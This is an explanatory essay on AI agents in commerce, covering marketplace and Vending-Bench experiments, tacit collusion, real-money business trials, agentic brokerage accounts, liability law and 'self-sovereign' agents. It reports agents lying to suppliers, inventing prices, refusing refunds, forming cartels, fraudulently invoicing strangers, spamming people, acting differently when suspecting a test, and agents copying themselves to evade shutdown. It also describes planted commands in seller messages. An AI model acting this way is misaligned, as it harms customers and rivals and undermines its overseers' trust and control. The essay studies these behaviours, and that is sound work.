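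The agents tended to accept the first suitable offer without waiting to compare it with others. Responding faster gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Sellers in such a market would have an incentive to spend money on faster replies and neglect quality. The harness could remove most of the bias toward early offers by collecting offers for a fixed period and showing them to the model together, in random order.

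When the search tool returned more businesses, most agents still contacted only a few, and customers got worse deals on average. A person might also stop after a few restaurants to save effort, but that doesn't explain the agents' behavior, because an agent can send a hundred messages with almost no effort.

Some of the businesses tried to manipulate buyers with fake awards, invented reviews or commands hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers under some attacks. All of these models are now old, and newer ones are generally better at resisting planted commands. It is less clear that newer models wait for a second offer, since a model that resists manipulation may still accept the first offer it gets.

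### Agents with no assigned roles

In both of these markets, the agents were told that they were there to buy and sell. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested what agents do when nobody gives them an economic role or strategy. Six identical agents shared a simulated world for up to 25 days. Each began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little for every call to the model, and dropped out at zero. An agent that gained no energy would last less than 13 days. New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, each open only to the agent assigned to it.

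In six worlds the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles. In six others they held the same election, but software assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the leader real control over the work increased inequality among the agents by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly through differences in energy. It also made the group better organised, with about 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned. The agents in these twelve worlds gave or lent one another energy 86 times, often just in time to keep the recipient going.

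Changes in wording seemed to matter less. Removing the instruction to survive, or replacing political terms with neutral symbols, had little effect on the behaviour each was supposed to drive. But when the researchers kept the energy figures and made running out of energy harmless, transfers fell from 41 to 1. The agents still competed for control of the puzzles and promised one another access to them 36 times.

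Zhang and Shang conclude that agents respond more to the rules the software enforces than to labels. DXRG's results suggest otherwise, since moving one sentence about fees changed how its agents traded. One difference is that DXRG's sentence was directly relevant to the next trade, whereas telling an agent to survive adds little when it can already see its energy running out. Zhang and Shang also tested each change of wording in only four worlds, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

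The claim that agents need productive work before they will trade is weaker still. It relies on one world without puzzles, in which no agent transferred anything. Agents also made no transfers in 2 of the 12 worlds with puzzles, so this result would not be very surprising even if puzzles had no effect on trade.

### Vending-Bench: a year with one goal

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Without help, the agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. In a multi-agent version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

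The prompt tells the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) presents this as the only instruction, but the published prompt is much longer and also states that the agent will be judged solely on its final balance.

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with an average of about $8,018. It also treated nearly everyone badly:

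- *Suppliers:* it falsely promised them exclusive business, according to Inc.
- *Customers:* it offered one a $3.50 refund, then thought better of it.
- *Rivals:* it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals who were desperate for stock, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

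Other models behaved differently under the same prompt. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who complained of a faulty item, whereas Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. The phrase may still have contributed to what the Claude models did. Andon Labs could measure its effect by running the same models for the same year with an instruction to maximise profit honestly.

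The newest results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The balances below are averages for a model running alone, but some of the conduct described comes from Arena games.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
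| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes; refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate deliveries |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; paid refunds |

The most profitable model never lied, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. But lying can get an agent a lower price. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real costs by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old distributor's price list.

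Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model could see, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The rule is sensible because models often misremember prices, though it may miss some lies. The harness has the purchase records, so it could guard against false prices by checking any price that an agent attributes to its current supplier before the email goes out.

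An agent that behaves better doesn't always run a business better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier models' deception, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices sometimes. The model also sent fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It did much better with less reasoning, so its honesty probably didn't cause the losses. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's context window, so the harness had to summarise the conversation more often and the agent forgot more.

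All of these scores are low compared with what a strong human strategy could make. Andon Labs estimates that amount at about $63,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The estimate is of what is possible, and a typical person might do far worse.

### How prices rise without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without discussing them. Suppose both sell identical cans of cola that cost them $1 each, and 100 customers a day buy from whoever is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices are equal. Prices move in steps of 10 cents.

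| Prices | First seller's daily profit | Second seller's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.00 | $50 | $50 |
| First charges $1.90, second $2.00 | $90 | $0 |
| Both charge $1.10 | $5 | $5 |

If the sellers competed only once, each would want to undercut the other, and the price would fall towards $1.10. But they compete every day and can see each other's prices. A seller that expects a lasting price war will weigh a gain of $40 today against a loss of $45 on every later day, and will probably leave its price at $2. Its rival can reason the same way. If both keep their prices at $2, customers pay 90 cents more per can, although neither seller has sent a message or promised anything.

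This works only if the sellers care enough about the future. Let *d* be the value of a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today. Keeping the price at $2 is worth 50 / (1 − *d*), and undercutting is worth 90 + 5*d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping the price at $2 is worth at least as much as undercutting when *d* is at least 40/85, or about 0.47. With five sellers, each earns only $20 a day at the high price, and the threshold rises to about 0.80. High prices are easier to sustain when agents check prices every few minutes, because an undercutter keeps its extra customers for minutes instead of a whole day.

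In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices over hundreds of rounds. The agents could see past prices and profits and keep notes, but they could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Prices still settled well above the competitive level. When the prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. An owner could choose a prompt with or without that reminder and not realise that the choice affected what customers paid.

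In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated markets where buyers and sellers both name prices. Seller agents colluded more when they could message one another, and how much they colluded depended on the model and on pressure from supposed superiors.

### Cartels in the Arena

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena can email their rivals, and many of their cartels were explicit agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted one, raised its drink prices by about 34%, and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened a price war against a rival that undercut the agreed price, the same threat that keeps the price high in the cola example.

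Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had taken part in cartels in earlier games. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about one time in ten.

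Agents that colluded didn't always win. Fable 5 finished last in its Arena runs, and in a July game that TechFeed describes, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400. The day after that game, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. That result is compatible with Opus 5's collusion, because an agent can fix prices with a rival without deceiving that rival, and tests for lying may not count price-fixing.

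Opus 5.5 then considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part. Within two months, a new version had apparently stopped colluding, which its predecessor had done in every game. This is encouraging, but Opus 5.5 played only four games, and an owner who upgrades the model can't assume the next version will be as restrained.

### When agents suspect a test

One objection to these simulations is that the agents may know nobody in them is real. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported that the model worked out it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". People lie in poker and Diplomacy without being dishonest elsewhere, and an agent might treat a simulated vending machine as the same kind of game.

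But suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make an agent behave better. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it thought collusion was "probably against the rules", and at other times it considered what punishments the simulation might contain. An agent like that could behave worse in a real market where it expected nobody to check. The simulations may therefore make some agents look more dangerous than they are and others safer.

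Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. This doesn't quite fit the idea that it was only playing a game, because a model that treated everything in a simulation as permitted would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect. It may equally have had more training against fraud than against price-fixing.

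### The same behaviour with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the closest real-world match for the deception. Seven leading models were each given $300 and a computer, told to make as much money as possible, and run for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoicing strangers, billing them $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and spammed them. The agents earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, mostly in model fees.

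Bottleneck Labs stepped in to void the invoices and disable the email accounts, but only after the messages had gone out. The recipients were real, and at least one complained publicly. This makes it hard to dismiss false claims about money as something that happens only in simulations, although some of the agents may have suspected a test. Mona, the café agent, also deceived real officials when it signed its emails with colleagues' names.

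The high profits haven't carried over to real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, agents started 15 businesses, and all of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 per business and no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business, though it sold nothing. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and lost about $203 per business. An agent that did nothing would have finished ahead of all three models, and ahead of most of DXRG's traders.

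The Vending-Bench software supplies customers, whereas a new website has to attract its own. The real businesses also had 77 hours rather than a year, and many sound human businesses lose money in their first week. So the trial doesn't rule out that these models could run a profitable business, but a Vending-Bench score is poor evidence that they can.

There is hardly any real-money evidence on price-fixing, because Luna and Mona each ran the only agent-managed business in their trials and DXRG's agents couldn't message one another. A fair test would put two agents in charge of competing vending machines with real customers in the same building, and compare their prices with those of two machines that people run.

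## Contracts and law: who holds the money and who bears the loss

In most of the controlled experiments, the money was imaginary or came from the organisers. In 2026, several US companies began offering brokerage accounts that let an agent trade for the customer. These customers, like the owners in DXRG's market, risk their own money. Before the agent places its first order, they agree to pay for its mistakes.

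### Four accounts for agents

The brokerage app Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading on 27 May. The customer opens a separate account, puts money in it and connects another company's agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude. At launch the agent could trade only shares, and only with the money in that account. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A command planted in a web page might therefore get the agent to reveal this information, though it couldn't make the agent sell shares in the other accounts.

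The agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and another that places it, but doesn't indicate that the agent must simulate an order before placing it. If Robinhood doesn't enforce that sequence, an outside agent's preview depends only on a standing instruction, which a model can fail to follow. Robinhood later added agents to its own app, and *Put institutional power to work* advertises approval of each trade, on by default. If the app holds the order until the customer approves it, that is a hard limit, though the customer can remove it.

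The crypto exchange Coinbase launched a similar service in June. Customers can give the agent its own portfolio or let it use their main account. Coinbase checks the agent's permissions on every call, and none of its agent tools can withdraw crypto or cash, except to pay an approved data provider up to 5 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, at a time. That cap doesn't limit the total, since 200 payments would come to $1,000. At launch, Coinbase promised that customers would "soon" be able to limit trade sizes and spending, and its later documentation lists maximum trade sizes and daily limits as available. The first customers may therefore have had to rely mainly on limiting how much money they put in the agent's portfolio.

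Public, another brokerage, uses the word "agent" for something narrower. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the customer types instructions, and a model turns them into transactions on a confirmation screen. The "Agent" is the set of transactions the customer confirms. Public then carries them out on schedule or when certain conditions are met, without warning the customer or asking again. The transactions can include money transfers as well as trades.

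SoFi's Composer works in much the same way. An AI helps the customer write trading rules and test them against past prices, and then ordinary software follows the rules. SoFi (2026) contrasts this with agentic trading, in which an AI keeps making decisions.

| Company | What the customer approves | Main hard limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The connection, and each trade if approvals are on | Trades only from the separate account |
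| Coinbase | Permissions and portfolios | No withdrawals; optional trade-size and daily limits |
| Public | A set of transactions, once | Executes only the confirmed transactions |
| SoFi | A set of rules, once | Executes only the chosen rules |

The two designs handle a misunderstanding differently. Suppose a customer gives Ana's instruction to sell anything that falls by a third, and a share bought at $90 rises to $150 and then drops to $100. It has fallen by a third from its peak but is still worth more than the customer paid. If the AI writes a rule with the wrong starting price, the software will repeat the mistake with every share, but the customer can find it by reading the rule. An agent that interprets the instruction afresh each time might sell one share and keep another, and the customer would have no rule to check.

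Testing a rule on past prices offers limited protection, because a rule can do well by luck. SoFi's customers can choose from more than 2,000 strategies written by other users. If each strategy had an even chance of beating the market in any given year, about 62 would have beaten it five years in a row.

### Who pays for a bad trade

All four companies leave investment losses with the customer. Robinhood's customers "assume all risk" for their agents' orders. Public's customers are solely responsible for checking the confirmation screen, and they can't cancel or reverse a completed transaction. If a trade departs from their instructions, they should report it and must act immediately to limit the loss. Public's agreement caps most of the company's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, so the cap is zero for a customer who paid nothing.

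Finder, a company that compares financial products, reviewed the terms of five platforms and reached the same conclusion about each. For Coinbase, it quotes terms that make customers fully responsible for their own trading. Its evidence on SoFi is weaker. Finder quotes a clause under which any deviation from the strategy is "done at the client's own risk", but that clause comes from Composer's *Legal Disclosures* (2021), written years before SoFi bought the company. The clause covers customers who override the algorithm's recommendation, so it doesn't settle who pays when the AI writes the wrong rule. Composer's *Terms of Service* probably does, because a broader clause there makes customers solely responsible for their investment decisions.

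Robinhood also offers to help with disputes, and its support team can compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. That comparison could be valuable, but Robinhood doesn't promise a refund. It is unclear how much of a conversation with an outside agent Robinhood can see, since it states in its disclosures that it doesn't monitor these agents.

Investor insurance doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad trades. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers of US brokerages for up to $500,000, including up to $250,000 in cash, if a firm fails and their assets are missing. SIPC does not protect against market losses, as Composer tells its customers. If an agent spends $10,000 on shares that fall to $4,000, the shares are still in the account, so nothing is missing for SIPC to replace. Cryptocurrency held at Robinhood has no SIPC protection.

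Companies that supply wallets and payment software to developers assign responsibility in the same way. Under Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use*, an agent is solely a tool of a natural person, who stays fully responsible for what it does. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, disclaims custody of the funds that agents spend through its payment service and leaves customers to decide whether a person should approve the payments.

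These contracts bind only the people who accept them. Someone defrauded by an agent usually hasn't accepted one, and can still sue the owner or the platform. US securities law also voids any contract term that waives compliance with it, so a broker can't use a disclaimer to escape a legal duty. The open question is which duties a broker has when an agent chooses the trade.

### Approving a purchase at the sale or beforehand

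Robinhood's Agentic Credit Card gives a shopping agent a virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. The customer can require approval of every purchase or let the agent buy on its own. In one of Robinhood's examples, the agent buys a newly released pair of trainers whenever the price drops below $300.

A shop or bank that receives an order from an AI agent needs to know whether the customer approved it. Google and a group of payment companies designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide proof of that approval. Google's announcement, *Powering AI commerce with the new Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* (2025), describes two procedures.

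If the customer is present:

1. The customer asks the agent to find some running shoes.
2. The agent returns with a basket that lists the exact items and price.
3. The customer approves the basket with a digital signature, and the payment goes through.

If the customer won't be present:

1. The customer signs a set of conditions in advance, such as the product, the highest price and the time allowed.
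2. The agent waits until an offer meets the conditions.
3. It then completes the basket and pays without asking again.

AP2 calls the signed records "mandates". Each is a narrower form of the mandate that owners give trading agents, and its signature shows whether anyone has altered it.

A customer's signature on a finished basket is strong evidence that they approved the purchase, but not that they read the basket carefully or that the agent looked for a better price. A signature given in advance is weaker evidence, because somebody still has to decide whether the purchase met the conditions. For example, Robinhood suggests asking an agent for a durable, five-star dog toy costing no more than $30. Software can check the price and the rating, but the customer and the shop may disagree about whether the toy is durable. Advance approval works best when the conditions are numbers or exact product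 names, such as the exit prices that DXRG's more successful owners set.

General-purpose personal agents are bringing these choices to many more people. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Their main rival is Meta's Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, though they may not have let the agent spend money. With agents like Dots, the developer writes most of the standing instructions, while a bank or card company holds the money and sets the hard limits. A customer with a complaint may have to work out which company's part failed.

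Card protections may not help much. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase doesn't count as unauthorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who connected an agent to their card and told it to shop will find it hard to argue that the agent had no authority. They could still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived.

### How often people approve, interrupt or look away

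Brokers could publish how many customers switch approvals off and how many trades the others reject, but the best usage data come from a study of a coding agent, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, but still in only about 9% of turns (a turn is the work between two messages from the user), compared with about 5% for new users.

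Very little of this concerns finance. About half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface were for software development, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic used Claude to assess the actions and estimated that about 73% had a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. These are guesses from limited context, since Anthropic often can't see what a customer's software does with an action or whether a person checks it first.

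The low share of irreversible actions is a good reason not to apply the coding figures to trading. A programmer who notices an agent's mistake can restore the earlier version of the code. Robinhood's notifications arrive when the agent trades, and Public's completed transactions are final. An investor who interrupts the agent can prevent further bad trades but can't undo those already made. Approving fewer actions in advance and interrupting more often may therefore be costly in trading, even if it is sensible in coding.

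### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Brokers and card companies can at least disconnect an agent. Some crypto projects promote wallets as a way to do without such companies, and claim that an agent that can earn and spend by itself is autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from the academic research group IC3, rejects this claim. Its argument has three premises:

- Paying without a person's approval is automation, whereas autonomy requires independence from human control.
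- Whoever runs the servers or the model can shut the agent down, however much is in its wallet.
- Agents can already use ordinary banks and payment companies through software, so they don't need crypto to make payments.

The survey concludes that a wallet gives an agent convenient access to payments but doesn't make the agent independent. It does accept that blockchain payments are harder for any one party to control than bank payments, but this is equally true when a person makes them.

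Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, seem to take the opposite side. They argue that agents that pay for themselves, and could keep running after their owners lose interest, are a near-term possibility. They describe four levels:

1. A person pays for the agent and can stop it by closing the program.
2. The agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs.
3. It rents new computers and copies itself to them, so that shutting down one copy doesn't end it.
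4. It also changes its own methods and code when its surroundings change.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Like the IC3 survey, Qu and colleagues hold that a wallet is not enough, because an agent at level 2 stops when its host shuts it down, even if it has plenty of money. To get beyond level 2, they also assume that an agent can earn more than it spends, rent computers without a person's identity, and make new copies faster than anyone removes them. Even if all of these came true, the survey's argument about wallets would still be right.

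Even an agent at level 4 would have some human direction. Qu and colleagues assume that it keeps pursuing a goal its developer chose, such as making money. The developer gives up approval, repair and possibly custody, but might keep a share of the income. In one arrangement the paper describes, all the copies use a wallet that the developer can empty, and in another, each copy pays the developer a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent wallets because they are more profitable for developers.

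### Can an agent pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected income over some period at least equals its costs. They count the cost of running the model, other tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. This is a sensible minimum, but an agent can meet it and still run out of money.

Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run, and each day it has a 30% chance of earning $40 and otherwise earns nothing. Its average income of $12 a day exceeds its cost, so it passes the test. But if it starts with $30, it has a 34% chance of running out of money in the first three days and a 68% chance of running out eventually. Starting with $300 reduces the chance of ever running out to about 2%. Qu and colleagues mention that agents need reserves, and someone has to provide the initial money.

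Copying doesn't solve the problem either. If each copy loses $5 a day, ten copies lose $50. The copies may also depend on the same model provider, which could cut them all off at once. An agent could avoid that risk by using a model that anyone can download, provided it can pay for the hardware.

The evidence that agents can buy computing without a person is fairly good. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, reports that the company Venice.ai sells access to models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. It also describes the agents in an experiment called Spore.fun as paying for their own model use, with no human able to stop them.

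Evidence of a steady income is much weaker. Qu and colleagues include Spore.fun among the projects they consider economically limited, most of which depend on issuing memecoins. Such an agent may pay its own bills, but the money comes from people speculating on its token and stops when they lose interest. Lobstar Wilde's trading fees had the same weakness. Qu and colleagues also cite Truth Terminal as a partly self-sovereign agent, but it is a poor example because its developer managed the wallet.

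Qu and colleagues' best example of earning by work is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. The claim comes from a LinkedIn post, and the $200 is income before costs. They mention another system that costs about $1 an hour to run. At that price, a week of continuous work would cost $168 and leave $32 for everything else. They also cite a 2025 test result in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Newer models are much more capable, but all 15 businesses that agents started for Andon Labs' December 2026 test lost money. The Stockholm café often spent as much on its model as it took in.

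The possibility that Qu and colleagues describe remains open, but none of their examples shows an agent supporting itself for long by selling useful work. A convincing test would require publishing the agent's full accounts for a year, listing gifts and token sales separately, and forbidding the owner from adding money.

### When nobody can return the money

Crypto payments are usually final, but Marino and Juels list three points where authorities can still intervene: exchanges that convert crypto to ordinary money, companies that hold customers' keys, and stablecoin issuers. An agent that holds its own key and avoids all three can keep what it has taken. A fraudulent smart contract can also keep attracting victims after it has been exposed, because usually nobody can delete it.

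Victims also need somebody to sue. Current law treats an agent as software, which can't own property, owe damages or appear in court, so responsibility falls on a person or company connected with it. But a blockchain address doesn't have a name attached, so the victim may not be able to identify that person or company. Even if they can, the person who launched the agent may be dead or bankrupt.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving such an agent a limited legal identity, as the law does for companies. A victim could then sue the agent itself, and the law could require it to carry insurance. They also warn that people could use the agent to avoid liability themselves. Suppose an agent cheats its customers out of $50,000, sends $48,000 to its developer and keeps $2,000. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover at most $2,000. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let authorities freeze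 the agent's funds while keeping those who enabled or profited from it liable.

The second half of that proposal is stronger. Freezing funds requires control over them, and nobody else has that control when an agent has sole custody of its key, unless the funds are in a stablecoin whose issuer cooperates. A court can order a person to hand over a key and punish a refusal, but a program has no liberty or reputation to lose. Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness, because careful developers would buy it but anonymous ones wouldn't.

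### What courts and regulators have said

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds, and the tribunal awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. By the same reasoning, a shop is probably responsible for what its agent tells customers. A customer who talked an agent into selling a Cybertruck for $1 would have a weaker claim, because courts often refuse to enforce a price that the buyer knows is a mistake.

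In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the crypto exchange Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling trades made at mistaken prices. A fault on the exchange had caused other customers' accounts to buy ether from B2C2's trading program at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer had known, since the program could only do what he had written. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, because an owner who told it to "make money" may not have known what price it would offer, and the engineers who trained it did not know about the trade.

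Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An owner therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that the agent made it alone. In a 2025 case that Qu and colleagues cite, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge did not decide whether the developers were liable, and a financial loss raises different questions from a death.

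A revised EU directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a customer who lost nothing but money on an agent's trades would need another legal basis for a claim.

In the US, the dispute over brokers' duties was still unresolved when Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 23 June. They asked who is liable for an agent's trades, whether the Commission had required limits on order sizes or funding, and when an agent's developer would have to register as an investment adviser. They also asked about herding, which DXRG's agents had already shown on a small scale. They requested answers by 31 July but had no power to compel them. Finder, writing after the letter, knew of no public reply.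 Finder attributes the letter to the House Financial Services Committee, but the seven members signed it on their own behalf.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokerages, has been more specific. According to Finder, FINRA warned in its 2026 report that an agent with a badly designed objective could make decisions that harm investors, and it told firms to supervise such tools. FINRA applies the same rules to AI as to other technology. This is straightforward when the broker runs the tool itself, but the rules weren't written for an agent the customer brings from another company.

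One of the letter's questions is whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it doesn't recommend or supervise the third-party agents that customers connect. If a customer connects ChatGPT and tells it what to buy, Robinhood can plausibly argue that it recommended nothing. That argument will be harder to make for the agents in Robinhood's own app, which come with tools to scan the market and trade, even if another company made the model.
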